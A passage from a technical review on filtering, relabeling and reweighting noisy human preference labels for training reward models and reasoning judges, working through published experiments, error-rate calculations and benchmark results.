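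Published estimates of $q$ are rough. If GPT-4 is right about the lowest group in the Fudan data, 84% of those labels are wrong and flipping them makes sense. But Yeh and Li found that removing pairs generally worked better than flipping them. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions with no product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Flipping a label doesn't fix a bad prompt, and it doesn't help when both responses are bad and the annotator had to choose one.

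Yeh and Li acknowledge that without ground truth they cannot measure how many flags are correct. A developer could estimate the proportion by having careful annotators recheck 100 flagged pairs, which is enough to distinguish a filter with 84% correct flags from one with 48%.

The calculation treats every pair as equally influential, which is less accurate for some flagged pairs than for others. On the study-advice pair, the wrong label pushes a scalar model with a gap of -5.86 at 99.7% of the maximum strength. A judge would probably prefer the advice in every rollout, so all its rewards would be equal and GRPO would make no update. The blatant label errors that models detect most easily are therefore the most harmful to a scalar model but probably the least harmful to a judge. Gains from filtering scalar models' data may overstate what a judge would gain.

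### Hard pairs look like mislabeled pairs

The main objection to these filters is that models may reject a label because the pair is hard. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than RM-R1, gives a good example. A user asks how long it takes to become a certified public accountant. The chosen response is a short summary that puts education at four to five years. The rejected response is longer and neatly formatted, but it puts education at two to three years and then mentions a requirement equivalent to about five.

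QwQ-32B, the model from which the judge was trained, identified the contradiction but still chose the longer response for its detail. The trained judge chose the short response because the longer one was inconsistent. A filter based on QwQ-32B would flag this label, although the label is easy to defend. Dropping the pair would have removed the kind of training example that could correct QwQ-32B's error.

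How often this happens depends on how accurate the filter is compared with the labels. Suppose a filter flags every pair on which its verdict differs from the label. Let $c$ be the filter's accuracy and $e$ the share of wrong labels, and assume that the filter's errors are unrelated to the annotators'. The share of flagged labels that are wrong is

$$
q = \frac{ec}{ec + (1-e)(1-c)}
$$

Most flags are correct only if $c > 1 - e$, meaning the filter is more accurate than the human labels. The table shows the result when 10% of the labels are wrong.

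| Filter's accuracy | Pairs flagged | Flagged labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 68% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 60% | 42% | 14% |

A filter model can be 95% accurate on easy pairs and 60% accurate on hard ones in the same dataset. If 10% of the hard pairs are mislabeled, it would discard six correct labels for every wrong one. The error rate among hard pairs would still fall to about 7%, but the only correctly labeled hard pairs left in training would be those the filter model already gets right.

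Where the disagreement is real, these filters can also remove minority views, as discussed earlier.

### A storytelling judge trained on rejected pairs

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, January 2026), which describes a storytelling judge, gives some evidence on whether rejected pairs are useful. The researchers started with over 4,000 pairs of story continuations labeled by professional screenwriters. Their teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged each pair twice, once in each order. For supervised training, Li and colleagues used the about 1,400 pairs in which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's label, along with the teacher's reasoning.

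They used the other 2,600 or so pairs for GRPO with the screenwriters' labels, together with new pairs on which several strong models agreed in both orders.

| Model | Agreement with screenwriters on 500 test pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| 32B scalar reward model | 54.1% |
| 32B judge after supervised training | 63.1% |
| 32B judge after GRPO | 68.3% |

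GRPO also added 6.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 4.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The results suggest that many of the rejected labels carried useful information, because training on mostly wrong labels would have pushed the judge away from the screenwriters' usual preferences.

The teacher's scores support the same conclusion. If Gemini 2.5 Pro also matched 60% of the training labels in each order, and matched in both orders on 35% of the pairs, its verdict changed with the order on about 50% and contradicted the label in both orders on only about 15%. Most of the rejected pairs would then be ones where its verdict depended on the order, which is not evidence that the label is wrong. The screenwriters would have to be wrong on more than about 28% of pairs for most of Gemini's disagreements to identify wrong labels, assuming 60% agreement and errors unrelated to the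 screenwriters'. A preference between two stories also may not be clearly right or wrong.

This is still not a clean test, because Li and colleagues did not train a version without the rejected pairs. The gain could come from the pairs on which the strong models agreed. The judge had already outperformed its teacher after supervised training, when it had seen only labels that the teacher reproduced. An appendix describes the GRPO data as synthetic consensus pairs and does not mention the rejected human pairs, so it is unclear what share of that data they made up.

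The reward rule in this experiment also makes wrong labels more harmful. Li and colleagues multiply the reward by 1.5 when the judge is confident but its verdict conflicts with the label. This is sensible if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, it increases the penalty for a confident, correct verdict.

### ReasonGRM and hard cases

Chen, Gao and colleagues finished training on hard cases alone. They used a version of the Skywork collection with about 80,000 pairs. After two earlier training stages, they sampled several verdicts on each pair and kept every pair where at least one verdict disagreed with the label. They then ran GRPO on these pairs without checking the labels.

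The RewardBench score rose only slightly, from 92.11% to 92.30%. Ordinary chat improved from 92.60% to 96.09%, but harder chat fell from 86.18% to 83.55% and safety fell from 91.82% to 90.81%. The decline in harder chat would be expected if the hard set contained many wrong labels, but it could have other causes, and some of the test labels for harder chat come from GPT-4. The experiment shows that training on unchecked hard cases need not ruin a judge, though not that it helps much.

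The method should also work less well as judges improve, because a better judge leaves fewer correctly labeled pairs in the hard set while the number of mislabeled pairs stays the same. Suppose 5% of all labels are wrong and the judge disagrees with every wrong label in at least one sample, so all the mislabeled pairs are in the hard set. If the judge also disagrees at least once with 20% of the correct labels, 21% of the hard set is mislabeled. If it disagrees with only 5% of them, 51% is mislabeled.

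In their first stage, Chen and colleagues instead skipped a pair if the model's verdicts on it were all correct or all wrong. They worried that forcing the model to learn from pairs it always missed could destabilize training. Under the GRPO formula, though, the verdict reward gives no signal on either kind of pair, so skipping them saves computation but doesn't protect the judge from wrong labels on pairs where its verdicts are split.

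### Telling the two apart

A stronger model can help separate hard pairs from mislabeled ones. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, also started with the 80,000 Skywork pairs but trained a judge that scores one response at a time.

1. They had a 4-billion-parameter model score both responses several times, and kept the roughly 29,000 pairs on which the chosen response won at most 60% of the time.
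2. They sampled about 12,000 of these, balanced by type of task.
3. For each pair, a much stronger model, Qwen3-Max, wrote three sets of criteria. Under each set, it scored both responses three times.
4. They kept a pair if, under at least one set, all three scores for the chosen response were higher than all three for the rejected one. About 5,700 pairs passed.

The small model finds pairs that are hard or mislabeled, and the stronger model keeps those whose labels it can reproduce. This is sensible, and it would probably keep the accountant example. But the roughly 6,300 pairs that failed still include any that were too hard for Qwen3-Max, even if their labels were correct.

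The test in the fourth step is also fairly lenient. If two responses are equally good and their scores are random with no ties, the chosen response sweeps a given set of criteria one time in 20. With three independent sets, the pair passes about 14% of the time.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by constructing pairs whose labels do not depend on a vote. A language model makes an answer worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, so the original should be preferred. After verification, the researchers keep the pairs on which a baseline reward model is unsure or wrong. This is the opposite of an agreement filter, and it makes sense here because the way each pair was made supports its label. Ordinary human preferences would need some other support, such as a second careful annotator.

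### When the models share their errors

A committee of models is useful only if its members make different mistakes. The table illustrates this with six models, each 80% accurate, judging 10,000 pairs, of which 2,000 have wrong labels. It gives the number of wrong and right labels flagged under three assumptions. In the middle row, all six models share one verdict on a random half of the pairs and judge the other half independently.

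| Errors among the six models | At least four votes against the label | All six votes against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,802 wrong, 136 right | 524 wrong, about 1 right |
| Shared on half the pairs | 1,701 wrong, 868 right | 1,062 wrong, 800 right |
| Always shared | 1,600 wrong, 1,600 right | 1,600 wrong, 1,600 right |

If the models' errors are independent, 93% of the majority's flags are correct. If their errors are shared on half the pairs and independent on the rest, this falls to 66%. Requiring a unanimous vote lowers it further, to 57%, because it removes many correct flags from the half where the models judge independently but almost none of the false flags that come from shared errors.

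Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models make more similar errors if they are accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. A committee of the six best models on a leaderboard may therefore share more errors than an average group of models.

Using models from different developers may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured these errors on several preference datasets and found them about as correlated between judges from different developers as between judges from the same one. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the newer one is more relevant here because it concerns preference judgments, while the earlier paper's main analysis uses multiple-choice questions.

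A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Shared errors like these can make a vote less accurate, and weak models may also have lowered its accuracy here.

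The reward-gap filter is especially prone to shared errors because all its models learn from the same labels. In the Fudan experiment, the ten models differed only in the order of their training data. Averaging them reduces random variation from training but cannot correct a bias in the dataset.

Filtering by agreement among models can make a systematic error worse. In the earlier example of 100 pairs where the worse response is longer, annotators labeled 60 wrongly and 40 correctly. Reward models that learn the annotators' preference for longer responses will tend to reject the 40 correct labels. If the filter drops all 40, every remaining label is wrong, and the push on those pairs goes from -0.2 to -1 times its clean value. A committee of outside models would avoid this only if its members did not also favor length.

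Models can also agree with each other more than with people for reasons other than wrong labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language model judges with a cheaper, more specialized kind of judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one specialized judge's confident errors. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading, unwritten conventions that the raters followed, and disagreement among the raters themselves. The data could not separate these causes.

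One remedy is to give less weight to redundant votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes CorrFilter, which ranks a pair lower if its support comes from judges whose errors are correlated. A developer still has to know how those errors are related, and no fixed voting rule in the paper works best for both error patterns it considers.

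## Relabeling pairs with a stronger model

A developer who suspects that a label is wrong can replace it with a stronger model's label instead of dropping the pair. A correct new label makes the pair useful for training the judge rather than harmful, but a wrong one may do more damage than a scattered human error, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes across similar pairs.

### What each option assumes

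Developers have three main ways to relabel.

- **Flip the flagged labels.** As shown earlier, this gives a cleaner dataset than dropping the pairs only if a large majority of the flagged labels are wrong.
- **Relabel everything.** A model judges every pair and its verdict replaces the human label. This assumes that the model is more accurate than the human labels, on hard pairs as well as easy ones.
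- **Send doubtful pairs to a reviewer.** The reviewer can be a careful person, or a model with a guide such as written criteria or examples that people have already labeled. This assumes that most errors are among the pairs that look doubtful, and that the reviewer is reliable on those pairs in particular.

If a filter flags every pair on which a model disagrees with the label, flipping the flagged labels produces the same dataset as relabeling every pair with that model. The results differ only if the filter has another requirement, such as a confident or unanimous verdict.

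Suppose a dataset has 7,000 easy pairs with 5% of labels wrong and 3,000 hard pairs with 30% wrong. A model is right on 95% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard ones, and its errors are unrelated to the annotators'.

| Treatment | Wrong labels out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Keep the human labels | 1,250 |
| Relabel everything | 1,400 |
| Send disagreements to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time | About 530 |

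The reviewer has to read about 2,000 pairs. More than 300 of the remaining errors are on pairs where the model and the annotators agreed on the wrong verdict, so the reviewer never sees them. There are more of these errors if the model shares the annotators' biases.

### Two-stage curation in Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human review with guided models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and used those to train scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

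Stage 1 covered up to about a million pairs, including all those that came with human labels. It worked as follows.

1. Language models describe each pair. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the preference is, and what the user probably wants, and they write a guideline for deciding that particular pair.
2. People verify some of the pairs with the help of these descriptions. They must use a search engine to check facts. They may consult language models, but they have to make the final decision themselves. Their verdicts are the gold labels.
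3. A scalar reward model trains on silver labels, which come from language models, and a program tests it on the gold labels.
4. The program looks for unverified pairs that resemble the gold pairs. It retrieves up to eight for each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong. If the reward model gives the right verdict a probability $p$ above one half, the limit is $8(1-p)$ rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 allows four new pairs and 0.9 allows one.
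5. Several language models label the new pairs. Each prompt contains similar gold pairs with their human labels, eight at most. Each model votes several times, and the program then combines the votes across models. The new labels join the silver set, and the process returns to step 3.

Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds. Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, labeling 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

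Stage 2 processed the remaining pairs, roughly 39 million, without human annotators. If the best reward model from Stage 1 agreed with a pair's label, the pair skipped relabeling. Otherwise, the guided language models decided the label. A further check used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. This check kept a pair only if its original label matched that model's verdict and also matched the verdict of either the language models or the best Stage 1 reward model.

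Most of this effort went into correcting labels that did not come from people, because Stage 1 had already taken all the human-labeled pairs. Annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs they could not decide.

The original labels seem to have been poor. When people checked random samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and 92% of those the models flipped. If the same rates hold for the 26 million kept pairs and the 14 million discarded ones, only about 59% of the original labels were right. Relabeling could therefore correct many errors here, but it would correct fewer in a carefully annotated dataset.

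The quality of the relabeling models also mattered. Liu and colleagues repeated the check with two of their older reward models combined. People agreed with 71% of the labels those models kept but only 60% of those they flipped, which is not much better than chance.

### How much the human guidance added

Liu and colleagues tested a version without human guidance, in which the reward model and language models filtered the same pairs with no gold examples in the prompts. After eight rounds, the average benchmark score was 74.2%, compared with 79.0% for the guided version and 72.2% with no filtering. Adding the rejected pairs with flipped labels raised the guided score to 83.0% but the unguided score only to 74.5%.

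Within a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points over using them without examples.

A separate test varied the resources available to the annotators, and it suggests that concluding only people are good at this would be too simple.

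| What the annotators could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0% |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4% |
| The same, with the model-written descriptions | 72.1% |
| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2% |

Annotators who saw only the text produced a gain of 0.4 points. This gain may be noise, because each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. Most of the improvement came from giving annotators the means to check things.

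The same pattern appears when different labelers try to reproduce the gold labels.

| Labeler | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures are somewhat biased toward the guided method because the gold annotators had used language models and model-written guidelines themselves, and the examples in the prompts came from the same annotators. On subjective pairs, 84% agreement could mean that the models learned the taste of fewer than 20 people. Still, the 63% for unguided models is a strong reason not to relabel subjective pairs without guidance.

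### A Gemini judge relabels Arena votes

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, relabeled purely human preferences from Arena, a website where users write a prompt, compare two models' responses and vote for one. They took 155,577 votes, excluding ties and longer conversations, and asked Gemini 3 Flash which response better served the user. Their prompt to Gemini listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where applicable, creativity.

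Gemini's verdict matched the human vote on 68.12% of the pairs and contradicted it on the rest, about 49,600 pairs. This agreement rate could have very different causes.

| Assumption | Votes that are right | Gemini verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini is never wrong | 68% | 100% |
| Both are equally accurate, with unrelated errors | 80% | 80% |
| The voters are never wrong | 100% | 68% |
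| 64% of pairs are toss-ups, and both are right on the others | No right verdict on the toss-ups | No right verdict on the toss-ups |

In the second row, relabeling would fix as many labels as it broke. Driss and colleagues call 68.12% the accuracy of Gemini's labels, which is fair if the aim is to predict votes, but it doesn't show whether Gemini or the voters were right when they disagreed.

Some of the contradicted votes probably came from careless voters, and some may have come from bots that Arena did not catch. Others were probably near-ties where the voter picked one response anyway, since excluding ties removed only the pairs that voters called equal. Many voters probably also wanted something that Gemini could not infer, because an Arena voter normally wrote the prompt and knows what they meant by it, while Gemini has only the text.

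Liu and colleagues' results suggest that Gemini's labels miss preferences that a model can learn. Their best reward model matched 79.8% of votes in a different set of about 16,000 Arena votes. If the two sets are similar, at most about 20% of votes are unpredictable, and at least 12 of Gemini's 32 points of disagreement reflect shared voter tastes that its labels don't capture. Relabeling would erase those tastes from the training data. The 12 points are a rough estimate because the two sets may differ in difficulty.

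### Mixing and weighting the two kinds of label

Driss and colleagues then trained scalar reward models with half a billion parameters on 45,000 human-labeled pairs, on 110,000 different pairs labeled by Gemini, or on both sets. They tested the models on 547 held-out human votes on expert-level prompts.

When every pair counted equally, the human labels alone gave the best result. Gemini's labels alone did poorly, even though there were more than twice as many. Combining the two sets did better than using Gemini's labels alone, but no better than using the human labels alone.

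The result changed when Driss and colleagues learned a weight for each pair, using another 3,000 human votes on expert-level prompts as a target.

1. Every pair $i$ starts with a weight $w_i$ of 1.
2. The reward model trains on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on pair $i$.
3. A program computes how the loss on the target votes, $L'$, would change if each weight were slightly higher. To do this, it differentiates through the steps of training.
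4. It raises the weights of pairs that lower the target loss and reduces the others:

$$
w_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L'}{\partial w_i}\right)
$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In practice, the program updates the weights several times during each training run and repeats the run several times.

With learned weights, Gemini's labels alone came much closer to the human labels, and the mixture gave the best result. Some of Gemini's verdicts were therefore useful for predicting human votes, even though the whole set was not. A developer needs trusted human votes to identify them, but the weights can overfit those votes. In some runs, the loss kept falling on the target set while it rose on the test set.

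The test votes came from the same website as the human training labels, which gives human labels an advantage. When Driss and colleagues trained on all 155,577 Arena votes and tested on science, math and coding pairs labeled by qualified annotators or checked against known answers, the loss was 0.663, only slightly below the 0.693 a model would get by scoring both responses in every pair equally. Training on Gemini's labels might have given a lower loss on those pairs.

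Driss and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that more data does not remove a relabeler's bias. In their setup, the correct value of a response depends only on one feature, such as accuracy. A biased labeler is right on half the examples and off by an amount $\delta$ on the other half, upward or downward depending on an irrelevant feature, such as length. However many examples the model sees, it learns to give the irrelevant feature a weight of about $0.4\,\delta$. Fine-tuning on a small, correctly labeled set reduces this weight but does not eliminate it. Using the small set to choose which biased examples to train on eliminates it in the limit, because the set is large enough to identify good examples. The proof assumes that a program can find the best subset and that the small set has no errors, so it explains why weighting can work but does not guarantee that it will.

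### How RM-R1 defends the label

When Claude's judgment contradicted the label, Chen and colleagues kept the label for RM-R1 and had o3 rewrite the judgment. They did this for roughly 2,200 judgments, about a quarter of the total.

The rewritten judgment is a useful example of how to decide a pair that Claude found hard if the label was right, but a fluent argument for the worse response if it was wrong. Chen and colleagues do not report checking whether any of the disputed labels were wrong. Suppose 10% of the labels were wrong and Claude's errors were unrelated to them. Claude would have to judge about 81% of the pairs correctly to disagree with a quarter of the labels, and about a third of the rewritten judgments, or 700, would then support a wrong label. With 5% of labels wrong, the share would be about 16%.

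A wrong label can also do more harm at this stage than under GRPO, where it has no effect if all the rollouts reach the same verdict. Imitation, by contrast, trains the judge to reproduce every token of the written argument, however unlikely the judge was to produce it.

RM-R1's scores show no obvious damage. The 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.2% on three benchmarks after imitation alone, compared with 76.6% for the same base model trained on only the labels of the same pairs. Imitation before reinforcement learning also raised the final RewardBench score from 90.8% to 91.4%. But most of the disputed pairs were harder chat tasks, and in that category the score rose only from 82.6% to 83.1%. Chen and colleagues did not train a version without the rewritten judgments, so the effect of those judgments is unknown.

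o3 could have judged the disputed pairs without seeing the label. If its verdict matched the label, its reasoning would have explained how it reached that verdict instead of defending a label it had been given. If its verdict matched Claude's, a person could have checked the pair. At the rates Liu and colleagues report, checking all 2,200 pairs would have cost at most about $1,500.

### Whether the judge learns from people or from the relabeler

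After relabeling, the verdict reward measures agreement with the relabeling model, so a judge earns the most reward by predicting that model's labels, including its mistakes. This can be harmful even if the new labels are more accurate overall. Suppose annotators are wrong on a random 20% of every kind of pair, while the relabeling model is wrong on only 5% of all pairs, but those are all the pairs in which the worse response is longer. By the net-push formula, the push on those pairs falls from 0.6 to -1 times its clean value, so the judge learns to prefer the longer response whenever it is worse, even though the overall error rate has fallen by three quarters.

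Relabeling also makes real disagreement between people look smaller than it is. A model that always prefers the long discussion of gold and silver necklaces would give every similar pair the same label, even if 70% of users wanted the short answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may not capture minority preferences.

A relabeling model may also favor responses written in its own style. More than 99% of the samples in Liu and colleagues' collection contain text written by language models, so a relabeling model could often be comparing its own responses, or those of a closely related model, with others. Liu and colleagues found strong biases that differed between language models, especially where a prompt had several good answers or none. They randomized the order of the responses and combined votes from models made by different developers, which should reduce the bias of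 any single model. These steps would not remove a bias that the models share, and as discussed earlier, models from different developers often make the same errors.

Their reward models seem less influenced by style than earlier ones. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more attractive style, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor. But RM-Bench varies length and formatting, so it does not directly test whether a reward model gives higher scores to text written by the models that labeled its data.

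A benchmark can also hide the problem if its labels come from the relabeling model or a similar one. The RMB benchmark uses GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked, and GPT-4o was among the models that labeled data for Liu and colleagues, so a higher score on RMB could partly reflect agreement with OpenAI's models. The table compares RMB with benchmarks whose labels come from other sources. Both reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B, and the last column combines the verdicts of the language models used for relabeling.

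| Benchmark | What decides the label | Skywork-Reward | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Relabeling models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB | GPT-4 ratings, checked by people | 66.6% | 86.4% | 82.6% |
| PPE Preference | Votes by Arena users | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.7% |
| PPE Correctness | Known answers and tests | 62.5% | 83.4% | 89.6% |
| JudgeBench | Correctness of the response | 62.9% | 80.0% | 87.8% |

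The gains are large on all four, so agreement with GPT-4 cannot explain most of them. The new reward model also predicted Arena votes slightly better than the models that had relabeled its data, which suggests it learned something about people beyond those models' judgments. On Liu and colleagues' own set of human judgments, it agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. These results are good evidence against the objection that relabeling only teaches a model to copy the relabeler, but they come from relabeling with human guidance. The new model also trained on far more data than its predecessor, so better labels account for only part of the gain.

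The choice of benchmark can still change which dataset looks best. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of about 40 existing datasets. The model trained on 100,000 raw Arena votes predicted Arena votes best, with 69.4% accuracy on PPE Preference, but it averaged only 61.7% over seven benchmarks. The model trained on a mixture from the Allen Institute for AI had the highest average, also 69.4%, but matched only 63.1% of the Arena votes. A developer who chose by the average would therefore reject the dataset that best predicted what Arena users prefer. That may be the right choice if correctness matters more than popularity, but the developer could not see this tradeoff from the average alone.

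Neither Liu and colleagues nor Driss and colleagues trained judges that reason in writing. Such a judge may gain less from relabeling than a scalar model does, especially if the relabeling model is similar to the judge. The new labels would then tend to match verdicts that the judge already gives in every rollout, and the judge learns nothing from those pairs under GRPO. A developer can measure the gain by testing the judge on recent human votes that the relabeling model has not changed or filtered, and reporting separate results for subjective pairs and for pairs where the worse response is longer.

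## Whether cleaner but smaller sets give better judges

Dropping contested pairs usually leaves a cleaner but smaller dataset, and only experiments can show whether training on that dataset gives a better judge. Most of the relevant experiments trained chat assistants or scalar reward models. They suggest that cleaning can help considerably when the labels are poor. The few results for judges trained by reinforcement learning are too confounded to support the same conclusion.

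### Assistants trained on cleaned pairs

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Eight flag pairs with the reward-gap filter, the committee vote or the GPT-4o check described earlier, then either drop or flip those pairs. The other five need no reward model or judge.

- Two methods look only at the prompts. A tagging model lists the topics and intentions in each prompt, and the filter keeps 6,000 prompts, chosen either for having many tags or for adding tags that the selection does not yet cover.
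- Three methods use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. They divide a response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt does not help to predict the response. One method drops pairs whose chosen response has a ratio above 1, along with those that have the lowest ratios. The other two subtract the rejected response's ratio from the chosen one's, and drop or flip the pairs with the smallest difference.

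For each version of each dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to the pairs. A separate reward model scored the resulting model's responses. The table gives the average scores without cleaning and with two versions of the committee filter. It also shows how many of the 13 methods beat no cleaning.

| Dataset | Training pairs | No cleaning | Drop if at least four of six models object | Drop if all six object | Methods that beat no cleaning |
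|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 6.00 | 7.29 | 6.28 | 8 |
| UltraFeedback | 54,825 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.05 | 3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 72,996 | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.27 | 6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8,677 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.21 | 5 |

Cleaning raised the score in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Dropping pairs by majority vote was the only method that helped on all four datasets. Dropping also beat flipping in 16 of the 20 cases where Yeh and Li tried both with the same filter.

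The PKU-SafeRLHF result is strange. Any pair that all six models object to also meets the majority filter's threshold of four, so the unanimous filter drops a subset of what the majority filter drops. Yet the unanimous filter halved the score, while the majority filter raised it by a third. Label quality can't easily explain this. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so unstable training is one possible explanation.

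Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each assistant with the uncleaned version on 200 prompts. With the majority filter, the cleaned version won or tied 65% to 77% of the time. Counting ties raises these rates, and two equally good assistants would each get 65% if 30% of comparisons were ties. In a check on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed well with human ones.

The reward scores may also favor the committee filter. An assistant trained on pairs selected by six reward models will probably also score well on a seventh that rates responses similarly. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models, and the majority filter still did best in most cases. But one of these, QRM, comes from the same developer as a committee member, and even QRM scored the assistant trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback slightly above all 13 trained on cleaned versions.

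### How much to drop, and from which datasets

Yeh and Li varied the share of dropped pairs for two of the filters and concluded that 20% to 30% is about right. The reward-gap filter's results on HH-RLHF fit that range, with the score peaking at 6.33 when 30% of pairs were dropped. On UltraFeedback, the filter's score fell steadily from 3.99 with 10% dropped to 3.73 with 40% dropped, always below the 4.11 without cleaning. Over all four datasets, the reward-gap filter beat no cleaning at only 6 of the 16 settings. Yeh and Li do not give the share that the committee dropped, so it is unclear whether the committee chose better pairs or just a better number of them.

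The majority filter's advantage was more consistent across training algorithms than across base models. With Llama 3 8B and eight algorithms, the filter raised the reward in 30 of 32 cases. With four other models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, it helped in all eight cases on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

This pattern is probably more useful to a developer than the average gain. HH-RLHF has many doubtful labels, while the HelpSteer2 labels had already passed Nvidia's spread test, so a second filter had less to remove. PKU-SafeRLHF is harder to explain this way, because Pan and colleagues estimated its noise at only 1.44%. But their estimate would miss pairs with two harmful responses, which the committee may have been good at removing.

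### What else cleaning changes

Fewer wrong labels are only one possible reason for these gains. The filter that keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags discards about 96% of HH-RLHF without checking any labels. It still raised the reward from 6.00 to 6.72, and its win-or-tie rate of 76% was the highest of any method on that dataset.

Better prompts may explain this, but so may shorter training. Yeh and Li trained for one pass in batches of 64, which means about 2,500 DPO updates on all of HH-RLHF and fewer than 100 on 6,000 pairs. Training on a random subset of the same size would help separate the two explanations, but their comparison doesn't include one. Lin and colleagues did test random subsets, and Mistral 7B scored 4.5 points higher when trained on the best of them than on all of HH-RLHF.

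Cleaning also changed which responses the assistants imitated before DPO. If a filter flips a label, the assistant learns to write like the response the annotator rejected. A judge never imitates the responses it compares, so some of the advantage of dropping pairs over flipping their labels may not carry over to judges.

Ties may explain part of the filter's benefit on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li list 9,125 pairs, which is the number before Nvidia removes ties. If they kept the ties, about a fifth of the pairs had an arbitrary winner, and a filter could help just by removing some of those pairs.

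### Scalar reward models trained on damaged labels

Another way to estimate what cleaning is worth is to add errors to a dataset and measure the loss. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, did this with a scalar reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and the HelpSteer2 preferences from -3 to 3. Besides scores, their model learns thresholds that divide the gap between two scores into seven levels. If $s$ is the second response's score minus the first's, the probability that the label is 1, a slight preference for the second response, is

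$$
P(1) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - s) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - s)
$$

where $\zeta_1$ separates ties from slight preferences and $\zeta_2$ separates slight preferences from clear ones. Training adjusts the thresholds and the scores together.

The first kind of noise Afsharrad and colleagues add moves a label one level up or down at random, stopping at -3 and 3. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% without noise and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% with it, even when the noise affected every label. They present this as robustness to realistic annotation errors.

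The result is less reassuring for a judge, because the experiment does not test labels that favor the wrong response. A shift of one level can turn a 1 into a 0 or a 2, but never into a -1, so it never reverses a preference. The experiment suggests only that the strength of a preference can be recorded quite carelessly.

The second kind of noise replaces a label with one of the seven levels at random, so a replaced label has a three-in-seven chance of favoring the wrong response and a one-in-seven chance of being a tie. The second column of the table shows the resulting share of wrong labels among those that favor one response, assuming the original labels were right and excluding pairs originally labeled as ties.

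| Labels replaced | Wrong labels | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 11% of labels wrong, the model lost 3.9 points on RewardBench and none on RM-Bench. The RewardBench loss may be chance. Afsharrad and colleagues used one random seed, and their score rose by 3.8 points when they increased the shift noise from 75% to 100% of labels, which better data can hardly explain. The clean model may also have trained for longer. Its RewardBench scores match those of a model in their main experiments that trained for eight passes over the data, while the noisy models trained for five.

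The loss of 8.6 points with 23% of labels wrong is harder to dismiss. Plesner and colleagues found a loss of at most 1 point in code generation when they reversed 20% of groups. The loss here may be larger partly because the wrong labels stay the same on every pass, and because obvious errors affect a scalar model most, as discussed earlier.

These figures give a rough upper limit on a filter's benefit. Cutting the wrong labels from 23% to 11% without losing any correct ones might gain 4.7 points on RewardBench and 2.6 on RM-Bench. A real filter would also discard some correct labels, and it would miss the errors that annotators and models share, which random noise does not reproduce.

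### What a smaller dataset costs

If training on fewer pairs does little harm, a filter that discards many good pairs may still be worth using. Several comparisons suggest that the harm is small for scalar reward models, at least on standard benchmarks.

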